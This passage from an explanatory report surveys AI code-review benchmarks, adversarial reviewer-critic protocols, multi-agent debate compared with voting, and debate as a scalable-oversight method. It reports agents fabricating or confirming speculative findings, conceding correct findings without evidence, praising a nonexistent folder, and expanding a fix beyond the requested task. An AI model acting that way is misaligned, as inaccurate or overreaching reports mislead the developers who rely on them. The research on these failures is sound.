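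Most of those findings were still probably real bugs. A panel of models that had to try to demonstrate each bug on the actual code confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings. A person who graded some of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it 93% of the time, excluding inconclusive cases. The maintainers are also still fixing bugs from the old versions. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%, because many of those bugs are not yet on the list of known bugs.

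Recall is more reliable, because reporting an unlisted bug doesn't lower it. But it covers only the kinds of bug that people fix. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle some of its permitted inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

Companies often report how developers respond to findings, such as the share they accept or mark as wrong. These figures leave out bugs the reviewer missed, because developers can respond only to the findings it reported.

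### CRBugBench

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), Yang, He and colleagues introduced CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks, each with one bug that people had confirmed. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code bases at one company.

Half of the open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. The other half contain a bug that got past any review the project did and was reported and fixed later. The researchers traced each of these later bugs to the pull request that had last changed the lines the fix replaced. This method can wrongly identify a pull request that only moved or tidied a line, so they used a language model to screen out doubtful cases. In a manual check of 40 bugs from both halves, 37 were valid.

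The agent gets the change, the author's description of it, and the project as it was at the time. Nobody tells the agent that the change contains a bug. It writes a review that ranks its findings by severity, and three models from different companies vote on whether a finding matches the known bug. The main measure is *recall@5*, the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first five findings.

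| Model | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

All the models ran in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The researchers also tried two Claude models in Claude Code, where both did worse. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so that comparison isn't independent.

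Opus 5 found an average of 71.9% of bugs across both kinds, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. A developer who read only the first finding in each of Opus 5's reviews would see 48.3% of the bugs found before merge and 36.2% of those found after it. Reading the first ten would show them 86.0% and 68.6%.

The 64.2% is the most useful number for a team that already reviews its code, because it covers bugs that human reviewers missed. Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well people review, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for the bugs people caught and 64.2% for the bugs they missed.

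CRBugBench doesn't measure precision. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, and the judges checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The other findings may have been real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes.

### Where the agents did worse

The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code. The changed lines alone were enough to reveal only 22.8% of the bugs there, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The researchers estimate that this difference explains a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest could come from training data, because a model may have seen an open-source project's later bug fix but can't have seen the company's.

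A regression on the open-source results separates several other effects and measures each as a change in the *odds*, the number of bugs found for each bug missed.

| Property of the change or the bug | Odds of finding the bug are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The changed lines alone reveal the bug | 2.62 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The change mixes more kinds of files | 0.80 |
| The change is larger, by one standard deviation | 0.59 |
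| The change is itself a bug fix | 0.52 |
| The bug affects usability | 0.45 |

When a change is one standard deviation larger, the ratio of bugs found to bugs missed is multiplied by 0.59. An agent that finds 72% of bugs, or about 2.6 for each one it misses, would then find about 1.5 for each miss, or about 60%. Bug fixes may be hard because the agent focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. Programming language and overall project size made no significant difference.

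The six large models in the study opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and made some finding about it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They used three-quarters of their steps for reading and searching, and only 8% for running code. Running code sometimes helped. On a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and reported that the code found a video ID on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried.

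Yang, Yang and colleagues found in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) that newer models also tend to fail at the diagnosis. This separate team, from the University of Illinois, collected 265 changes that had introduced security holes into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the holes. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the hole but got the cause wrong. A benchmark that gave credit for naming the right file would count those misses as successes, so an agent that found 75% of the holes, and whose misses followed the average pattern, would score 92%.

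Some of the mistakes in CRBugBench came from models trusting the code's author. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a comment beside a condition and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The condition was wrong, but every model accepted it as correct. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The researchers found these cases by reading 20 selected tasks, so nobody knows how common such mistakes are.

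The same thing could easily happen on the login page. A reviewer who read in the description that every failed login produces the same message might accept that without comparing the two messages. A team can reduce the risk by telling the reviewer to test each statement in the description.

### One thorough review or several

CRBugBench also tested whether several agents review better than one. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol different instructions and kinds of help. When a setup had three or five reviews, an orchestrator merged them into one ranked list.

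| Arrangement | Found before merge | Found after merge | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, standard instructions | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, asked for more findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by three different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| An orchestrator with sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |

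Asking one agent for a longer list of findings did about as well as combining five reviews, at roughly a sixth of the cost. The standard instructions limit the agent to important findings, so it had apparently left out real bugs. The change made almost no difference to Opus 5, which already wrote much longer lists.

Three different models did no better than the same model run three times, although Song's mixed pairs of reviewers found more planted errors than pairs of Claude reviews. The orchestrator may explain the difference. Its merged lists were hardly longer than a single review, so it must have dropped many findings that only one reviewer had made, which are the ones a different model is supposed to add, whereas Song counted everything that either reviewer found.

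### Why c-CRAB's scores are so much lower

Automated review looks much weaker on an earlier benchmark, c-CRAB. For *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turned each of 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the comment is addressed. A review tool comments on the pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code based on those comments, and the harness runs the test.

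Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin Review 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. The paper's headline figure of about 40% refers to the 41.5% of tests that at least one of the four tools passed. Human reviewers score 100% by definition, because the tests come from their comments.

The CRBugBench figure most comparable to c-CRAB's results is the 79.6% for bugs found before merge, since both benchmarks use problems that human reviewers had raised. It is 47.5 percentage points higher than the best single tool's result in c-CRAB. Some intermediate results help break down this gap.

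| Result | Score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on c-CRAB, all tests | 32.1% | |
| Claude Code on c-CRAB, only tests that run the code | 38.1% | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on CRBugBench | 59.1% | +21.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench | 79.6% | +20.5 |

Newer models explain about 20 points of the gap, assuming Claude Code ran on a model about as strong as Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues don't name the models behind the tools, and if Claude Code used a weaker one, the share would be larger.

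Another benchmark supports the idea that the model matters a great deal. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, and the best agents found only a third. But those agents ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, which are older models. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the CR-Bench-v2 bugs when it reviewed and revised its own findings, and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that were discovered after merge. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and harnesses differ, but it doesn't suggest that CRBugBench is unusually easy.

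**Issue types.** CRBugBench includes only bugs, while many of the comments in c-CRAB concern documentation, design or maintainability. The tools did poorly on these, passing between 7.9% and 27.0% of the maintainability tests, and better on bugs and unusual inputs. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code, and the rest inspect its text. Leaving out the text inspections raises Claude Code's score by 6 points and Codex's by 18. However, this also removes some of the effect of scoring, and each of the 42 remaining tests is worth more than two points.

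**Scoring.** The remaining 21 points probably come largely from c-CRAB's stricter scoring. In one case, a new database field allowed at most 200 characters, and the human reviewer wanted a field type with no limit. Claude Code also noticed that 200 might be too short, but it suggested matching a similar field that allowed 400. The test checked for the unlimited type, so Claude Code failed. CRBugBench's judges would probably have accepted its comment, because they check whether the agent found the problem, not whether it proposed the same solution.

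Differences in projects and harnesses also contribute to the 21-point gap. Another difference narrows it, because c-CRAB counts all of a tool's comments, while the CRBugBench figures include only the first five. Scoring the same reviews by both methods would show how much the method matters, but nobody has done that yet.

The tools scored low in c-CRAB, but when two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments, they judged 84% useful. Most of the comments concerned something other than what the human reviewer had raised.

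### What happens in real projects

Benchmarks show what a reviewer can find in an old change but not what developers do with its findings, which field studies can partly show.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, Mining Software Repositories conference, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents. It compared those that only automated reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on.

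| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that automated review makes pull requests fail. A maintainer who has no interest in a change may never comment on it, which leaves only the automated comments. Whether a change is merged doesn't measure the quality of its review either, since a good review can expose a bad change and lead a maintainer to close it.

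The researchers also blame noisy comments. They counted an automated comment as useful if it contained words that suggest a serious problem. By this measure, at most 30% of the automated comments were useful in 60% of the 98 closed pull requests. They did not run the same search on the merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. A keyword search would also miss a serious problem described in ordinary words, such as "this tells a stranger who has an account". The most common reviewer in the sample was GitHub's security bot, which mostly reports the results of static checks.

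Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, measured how often agents review each other's code. They identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, and 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, though some pull requests were in both groups. Copilot reviewed most of its own work, while other companies' products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's. The data cover only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed the same pull requests too.

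Three of the four reviewers with enough data wrote more comments on their own product's code than on code from other products. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. A few pull requests with very many comments caused most of the difference, and the pull requests in the two groups may differ in size and subject. The study doesn't measure whether any comment was correct. The most common arrangement in the study was a product reviewing its own code, which is also the arrangement where the writer's and reviewer's errors are most closely related.

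The weakest results come from files that contain instructions for coding agents, such as a project's rules about which commands to run. A bad rule can affect everything an agent later does in the project, but no test fails when someone adds one. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (November 2026), Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found that 71.9% got no substantive review of the instructions from a person or an AI. Cloudflare has a specialist reviewer for such files.

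The researchers then had three agents review 446 of these pull requests, with access to the whole project, and compared the results with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9% of those concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. About a third of the human concerns were about something missing. The agents raised one of the 146 concerns that a rule was pointless, and none of the 38 that a rule described something that didn't exist. In one project, the instructions referred to a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the folder structure as correct.

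These figures probably make the agents look worse than they are. Whether a rule should exist is often a matter of opinion, and the researchers did not test how often two people would raise the same concerns. The agents also got no credit for valid concerns that only they raised. But the authors later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, so most of those were worth raising.

### From recall and precision to outcomes

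Suppose a team's changes contain 100 bugs, and the automated reviewer has a recall of 64% and a precision of 50%. The recall is about what Opus 5 achieved on the bugs found after merge. The precision is a guess, since CRBugBench doesn't measure it. The reviewer finds 64 bugs and misses 36. Because only half its findings are real, it reports 64/0.5 = 128 in total, so the developers also read 64 false alarms.

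A more cautious reviewer might report only what it is almost sure of, finding 20 of the 100 bugs with one false alarm. The table also includes the costs from the earlier budget, which were five minutes of a $100-an-hour engineer's time to read each finding and $400 to repair each bug that reaches customers.

| | Thorough reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% | 20% |
| Precision | 50% | 95% |
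| Bugs that pass | 36 | 80 |
| False alarms | 64 | 1 |
| Cost of reading the findings | $1,067 | $175 |
| Cost of the bugs that pass | $14,400 | $32,000 |
| Total | $15,467 | $32,175 |

The thorough reviewer costs less than half as much overall, even though half of its findings are wrong. This comparison assumes that no test or person catches the remaining bugs, and it leaves out the cost of the review and of fixing the bugs it finds. It also assumes that developers act on every correct finding, which is less likely when there are so many false alarms. If they acted on only half of the correct findings, 68 bugs would get through and the total would rise to about $28,300. The thorough reviewer is no longer cheaper if developers act on fewer than about 35% of its correct findings.

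The cautious reviewer would still look better in a company's statistics. Developers would mark at most one of its 21 findings as wrong, and they would have no findings to mark for the 80 bugs it missed. Precision doesn't depend on missed bugs, so a reviewer that reported only one of 100 bugs, with no false findings, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

The rate of findings that developers mark wrong may not even measure precision. If they marked one of the thorough reviewer's 64 false alarms as incorrect and ignored the other 63, the rate would be 1 in 128, or less than 1%. Anthropic's similar figure for its own product is therefore weak evidence of precision and no evidence of recall.

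In CR-Bench-v2, judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's review product, as useful, but the product found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that read only the comments would probably be satisfied with the product. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reviewer on known bugs before relying on it.

A team can use bugs it has already fixed to test an automated reviewer. The team finds the pull requests that introduced the bugs and runs the reviewer on them without mentioning the bugs. Somebody then counts how many of the bugs the reviewer reported and reads a random sample of its other findings to see how many are real. With 50 past bugs, a measured recall of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. That is too wide to choose between two good reviewers, but narrow enough to identify one that finds only 8%.

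## Making agents argue with each other

A review pipeline can have a second agent try to disprove a reviewer's findings. In *adversarial review*, the two agents then exchange messages until they agree. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Neither method has an outside judge, so a mistake goes uncorrected if the agents agree on it.

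### A reviewer and a critic

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a protocol with three agents. The main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for faults in the code, and a critic looks for faults in the review.

1. The main agent writes a version of the code, which nobody may change until step 5.
2. The reviewer reads it and writes a report that either approves the code or asks for changes.
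3. The critic, a fresh agent with the same material, checks whether each fault in the report is real and whether the reviewer missed any. It then agrees or disagrees with the report.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer replies with a revised report, and the critic reads that one. This continues until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. The main agent fixes the faults in the final report, and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer finds nothing on its first reading and the critic agrees at once.

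Keeping the code fixed during the argument stops the main agent from "fixing" a false alarm that the critic was about to reject.

Qiu and Gill tested the protocol with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on three benchmarks. They used 105 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. SWE-PRBench compares an agent's review comments on 100 real pull requests with those of human reviewers. They also used the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 faults to fix. The table gives the share of tasks solved, except for SWE-PRBench, where it gives the F1 score, from 0 to 1.

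| Method | LiveCodeBench | SWE-PRBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | | 71.6% |
| Main agent reviews its own code | 77% | | |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review with evidence rule | | 0.533 | |

MARS is an earlier method with five agents: an author, three reviewers that can't see each other's work, and an agent that weighs their reviews. On LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved about five more puzzles than MARS and ten more than the main agent did without review. Qiu and Gill give no margins of error, and a gap of five puzzles out of 105 could easily be luck. They also give MARS a score of 85% in one passage but 82% in their table. The 82% is probably right, because it matches the five-point gain they report in that same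 passage.

ICML lists two versions of the paper, and their abstracts report that Adversarial Review beat different baselines on LiveCodeBench. The version subtitled *Structured Disagreement for Grounded Agentic Code Review* refers to a five-agent baseline, which is MARS. The version subtitled *Cooperative Code Review through Structured Disagreement* refers to an unnamed six-agent baseline, which could be another system or MARS with an extra agent. The abstracts otherwise describe the same protocol and the same pattern of results.

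On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review fixed 376 faults, compared with 358 for the main agent alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens, so each of the 18 additional fixes took roughly as many extra tokens as 97 runs of the main agent alone. Some of the gain may also come from planning rather than argument. The instructions for Adversarial Review required a written plan, which the reviewer and critic had to approve before the main agent wrote any code, and the other two methods had no such plan.

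### Agreement without evidence

On SWE-PRBench, where the agents only reviewed code, the original protocol did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill read some of the exchanges and found two causes.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful ones. The critic confirmed all of them and added its own speculation. The judge, GPT-5.2, marked three of the five comments as fabricated.

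In the other case, the reviewer approved a change, but the critic raised a bug that the researchers confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left the bug out. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught the bug.

Both are examples of false consensus, which also appeared when planted claims spread through teams. Here the protocol caused it, because the exchange ends only when the reviewer and critic agree or run out of rounds, which makes giving in the quickest way to finish. Someone who reads only the final review might mistake the agents' agreement for independent confirmation.

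Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts. The critic must now agree with a finding, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or disagree without such code. An objection without such code counts only as a request for evidence. The reviewer must then either keep the finding and cite code that confirms it, or drop the finding and cite code that refutes it.

Suppose the login page stores the number of failed attempts in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. Anyone who deletes the cookie gets five more guesses. The reviewer reports that a stranger may be able to reset the count. The critic calls this speculative because the rules file already locks an account after five failures. The rules file does do that, but the objection doesn't address where the count comes from. The reviewer withdraws the finding, both agents approve the page, and the shop's owner merges it.

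Under the evidence rule, the critic can't cite a line showing the count is safe, so it can only ask for evidence. The reviewer now has to trace the count. The function in the rules file receives it from agent C's server code, where one line reads it from the cookie. The reviewer keeps the finding and quotes that line. The critic reads the line and agrees, this time for a reason the shop's developer can check.

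With the rule, the F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best of the methods tested. But Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on SWE-PRBench and then tested it on the same 100 pull requests, so it may do less well on new ones. They also don't report how often agents gave in before and after the change, and some of the improvement could come from fewer doubtful comments. Under the new prompt, the reviewer must also include any bug that the critic adds. This would have kept the bug in their example, but it could also let in false alarms.

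The evidence rule is only an instruction, and an agent can cite a real line that doesn't support its point. A harness could at least check that the cited line exists. The SWE-bench Verified result came from the protocol without this rule, so nobody knows yet whether the rule also leads to better code.

### Debate compared with a vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that language models improve by arguing. Each agent answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and updates its own. After a few rounds, the agents vote. This method beat a single model on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, chess moves and factual questions.

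But a debate among several agents also produces many more answers than a single model does, so a fairer comparison is a vote among repeated runs of one model, called *self-consistency*. If voting does as well, having the agents read each other's work adds nothing.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. Some debate systems outperformed every other method after the researchers tuned settings such as how readily the agents agreed. A developer would have to find such settings for each new task.

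*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting by comparing a vote among five agents before they had talked with the vote after a debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) instead matched the number of answers. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so the paper compared each debate with a vote among nine separate answers.

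| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 small models, four benchmarks | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The first two rows understate the case for voting because the vote used only the agents' first answers and so took less computation than the debate. But they also overstate it, because Qwen's whole gap comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's results favor voting more broadly, on five of the seven benchmarks.

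In Ferreira and colleagues' test, debate scored about the same as voting on mathematics and general knowledge questions and 2.3 points lower on commonsense questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, since agents had to reread each other's answers every round. When different models debated, they scored about one point lower than the same mix of models did by voting. Assigning the agents personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made them less accurate.

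The same researchers found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some debates were too long for some models to take in, and the software gave no warning. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before they fixed this, and the two were level afterwards. Earlier studies may have had the same problem.

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared voting with debate under the same limit on how much each agent could read and write. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest with tight limits and nearly disappeared with generous ones.

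Their explanation is that reading uses up the room an agent needs to think. If an agent has *W* tokens in total, the question takes *q*, each message from another agent takes *m*, and other instructions take *c*, then an agent in a group of *n* has

*W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m*

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, 200 for the question and instructions together, and 500 per message, an agent in a group of three has 2,800 left. In a group of eight it has 300, which may not be enough to finish a calculation. Current coding agents have far larger contexts, so this matters less for them, though they still pay for every token they read.

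These studies mostly test small or old models on short questions with known answers. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones already answer nearly everything in such benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most also use the same design, in which every agent reads every message word for word and the group then votes. Researchers adopted this design by convention and didn't systematically compare it with others. The results are therefore strong evidence against that design but weaker evidence against argument in general.

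### How a group talks itself out of the right answer

A debate can lower accuracy. Suppose a customer of the shop mistypes her password three times and the site locks her account, although the limit is five. Five agents look for the cause. Two correctly conclude that the page and the server each count every failed attempt, so three mistakes count as six. A third thinks somebody set the limit to three, a fourth thinks failures from last month still count, and a fifth suspects that a stranger is trying to log in to her account.

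| Stage | Double counting (correct) | Old failures | Other answers | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 1 | 2 | Double counting |
| After one exchange | 2 | 3 | 0 | Old failures |
| After two exchanges | 1 | 4 | 0 | Old failures |
| After three exchanges | 0 | 5 | 0 | Old failures |

A vote on the first answers would have been right, because two agents gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. But the fourth agent's explanation is long and confidently worded, and the other two wrong agents adopt its answer. The two correct agents are now outnumbered three to two. One switches to the majority's answer, which leaves the other alone, and then it switches too.

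No agent ran the code or found a new fact. Yet an orchestrator that saw only the final answers would have more confidence in the unanimous wrong answer than in the correct one that only two of five agents supported. The harness should therefore keep the first answers.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found the same pattern in groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tried ten combinations of these models on three benchmarks, and debate lowered the group's score in 21 of the 30 cases, often by only a point or two. The largest drop was on exam-style questions, where the score of a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other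 agent shared it.

Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. The standard prompt may have encouraged some of these changes, since it includes an instruction to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice."

Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite, with more corrections than harmful changes. When the first majority was wrong, debate overturned it 43% of the time in groups running one model and 64% of the time in groups mixing models. So whether debate helps on average depends on the models and the task. Even in their study, though, debate did no better than voting.

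People defer to majorities too. In Asch's 1951 experiments, participants went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer in about 32% of trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a baseline for models. Deferring is often sensible, since the majority may know better. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups gained when an agent adopted a better majority answer, but a single switch to a worse one could leave the group worse off.

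An agent that gives in may not be convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had joined a majority against their own first answer, and found that the premise behind that answer was still detectable in all four. Agents running the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when they could see their first answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. A developer should at least keep each agent's own first answer in its context.

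### Why more rounds add little

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which an agent counts the answers it reads. Suppose an agent starts with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers and adds a point for each. If the agents that wrote them are also right 60% of the time, it adds three right points and two wrong ones on average. This brings its total to six right points out of ten, so its chance of answering correctly is still 60%.

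In any one debate, the agent may read four right answers and rise to 70%, or only two and fall to 50%, but these changes cancel out over many debates. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round.

The model assumes that agents respond to how often each answer appears rather than to the quality of the arguments. If sound arguments persuaded agents more often than unsound ones, accuracy would rise with each round. The flat results suggest that these agents couldn't tell sound arguments from unsound ones reliably enough to improve accuracy.

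Talking also makes the final vote less useful, because agents that have read each other's answers tend to repeat each other's errors. Nguyen and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent votes *n* agents are worth if each pair has a correlation of *ρ*:

*n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

Five agents' votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes. If debate raised the correlation to 0.8, they would be equivalent to only 1.2. This does no harm if the agents have all moved to the right answer, but if they haven't, the vote can no longer correct them.

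### When an argument is worth having

Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. This required the answer key, so it isn't practical for exam questions, but in software a test can often take the key's place.

A critic that can run a test is therefore the most useful kind. For the locked account, it could enter one wrong password and check the counter. If the counter goes from zero to two, the agents have confirmed double counting and have nothing left to debate, even if four of them had confidently predicted otherwise.

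A critic that can't run the code can still cite a line of it. In one SWE-bench Verified task, clearing a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib also erased the setting that hid some of its labels. The main agent working alone and MARS both added code to restore the setting afterwards, and both fixes failed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The main agent then changed the code that erased the setting. This fix passed the tests and was less than half as long as the others.

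Argument can also help when the critic has information that the author lacked. On the login page, a critic with access to the customer data could have pointed out the couple's shared email address. The debates above gave every agent the same question and no new facts, so they had little to learn from each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* notes that a team may beat a single agent only because it had more information, though a developer would still benefit from that.

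Evidence doesn't settle every disagreement. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the main agent had to add one option to the table-writing code in the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone used the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and this larger change failed tests that a plain 24-line fix had passed. A critic should therefore also check whether a finding concerns the job the owner requested.

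Debate uses many tokens, so it makes sense to reserve it for questions where the agents' first answers differ. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions that the agent had already answered correctly. But disagreement is only a rough guide to whether debate will help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to choose questions for debate from three initial votes, and found cases where debate was safe but not cases where it was useful.

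One exchange is usually enough. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the length of debates among ten mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. If the agents still disagree then, the harness can run a test that distinguishes between their answers. If no such test exists, it can give both answers and their evidence to the person approving the change.

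## Using debate to help a judge who knows less

When two agents still disagree and no test can settle the matter, the person approving the change has to choose between their answers, often knowing less about the code than either agent. *Judged debate* addresses this by having two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks the winner, so the debaters don't vote or have to agree.

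Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they were at OpenAI. They mainly wanted it for training, because a person can't reward a model for good answers without knowing which answers are good. Developers can also use it on finished work, which is how most experiments so far have tested it.

### The argument for debate

In the original proposal, two debaters see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner, and one debater's win is the other's loss. For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may have known nothing about passports, now has to decide only whether two weeks is soon enough and whether Bob is right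 about the service.

Irving and colleagues expect honest debaters to win, which depends on four premises:

1. A judge who can't evaluate a whole answer can still evaluate one small claim in it.
2. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.
3. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
4. Training finds the debaters' best strategies, or comes close.

If all four premises hold, training models to win debates will also train them to answer honestly. Irving and colleagues call the third their central claim, and they say only experiments can show where it is true.

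They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computing they need. Here the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single powerful model gives *H* an answer with evidence, *H* can settle the problems in the class NP, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check.

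With a debate, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A list of good moves doesn't prove it, because the opponent might reply differently. But two perfect players can play the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. In symbols, the first debater wins on question *q* if

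∃*x*<sub>1</sub> ∀*x*<sub>2</sub> ∃*x*<sub>3</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1

This means the first debater has an opening statement *x*<sub>1</sub> such that, for every reply *x*<sub>2</sub>, there is a further statement *x*<sub>3</sub>, and so on, until *H* accepts. Most mathematicians believe PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, so it can't show that debate works for real models and people.

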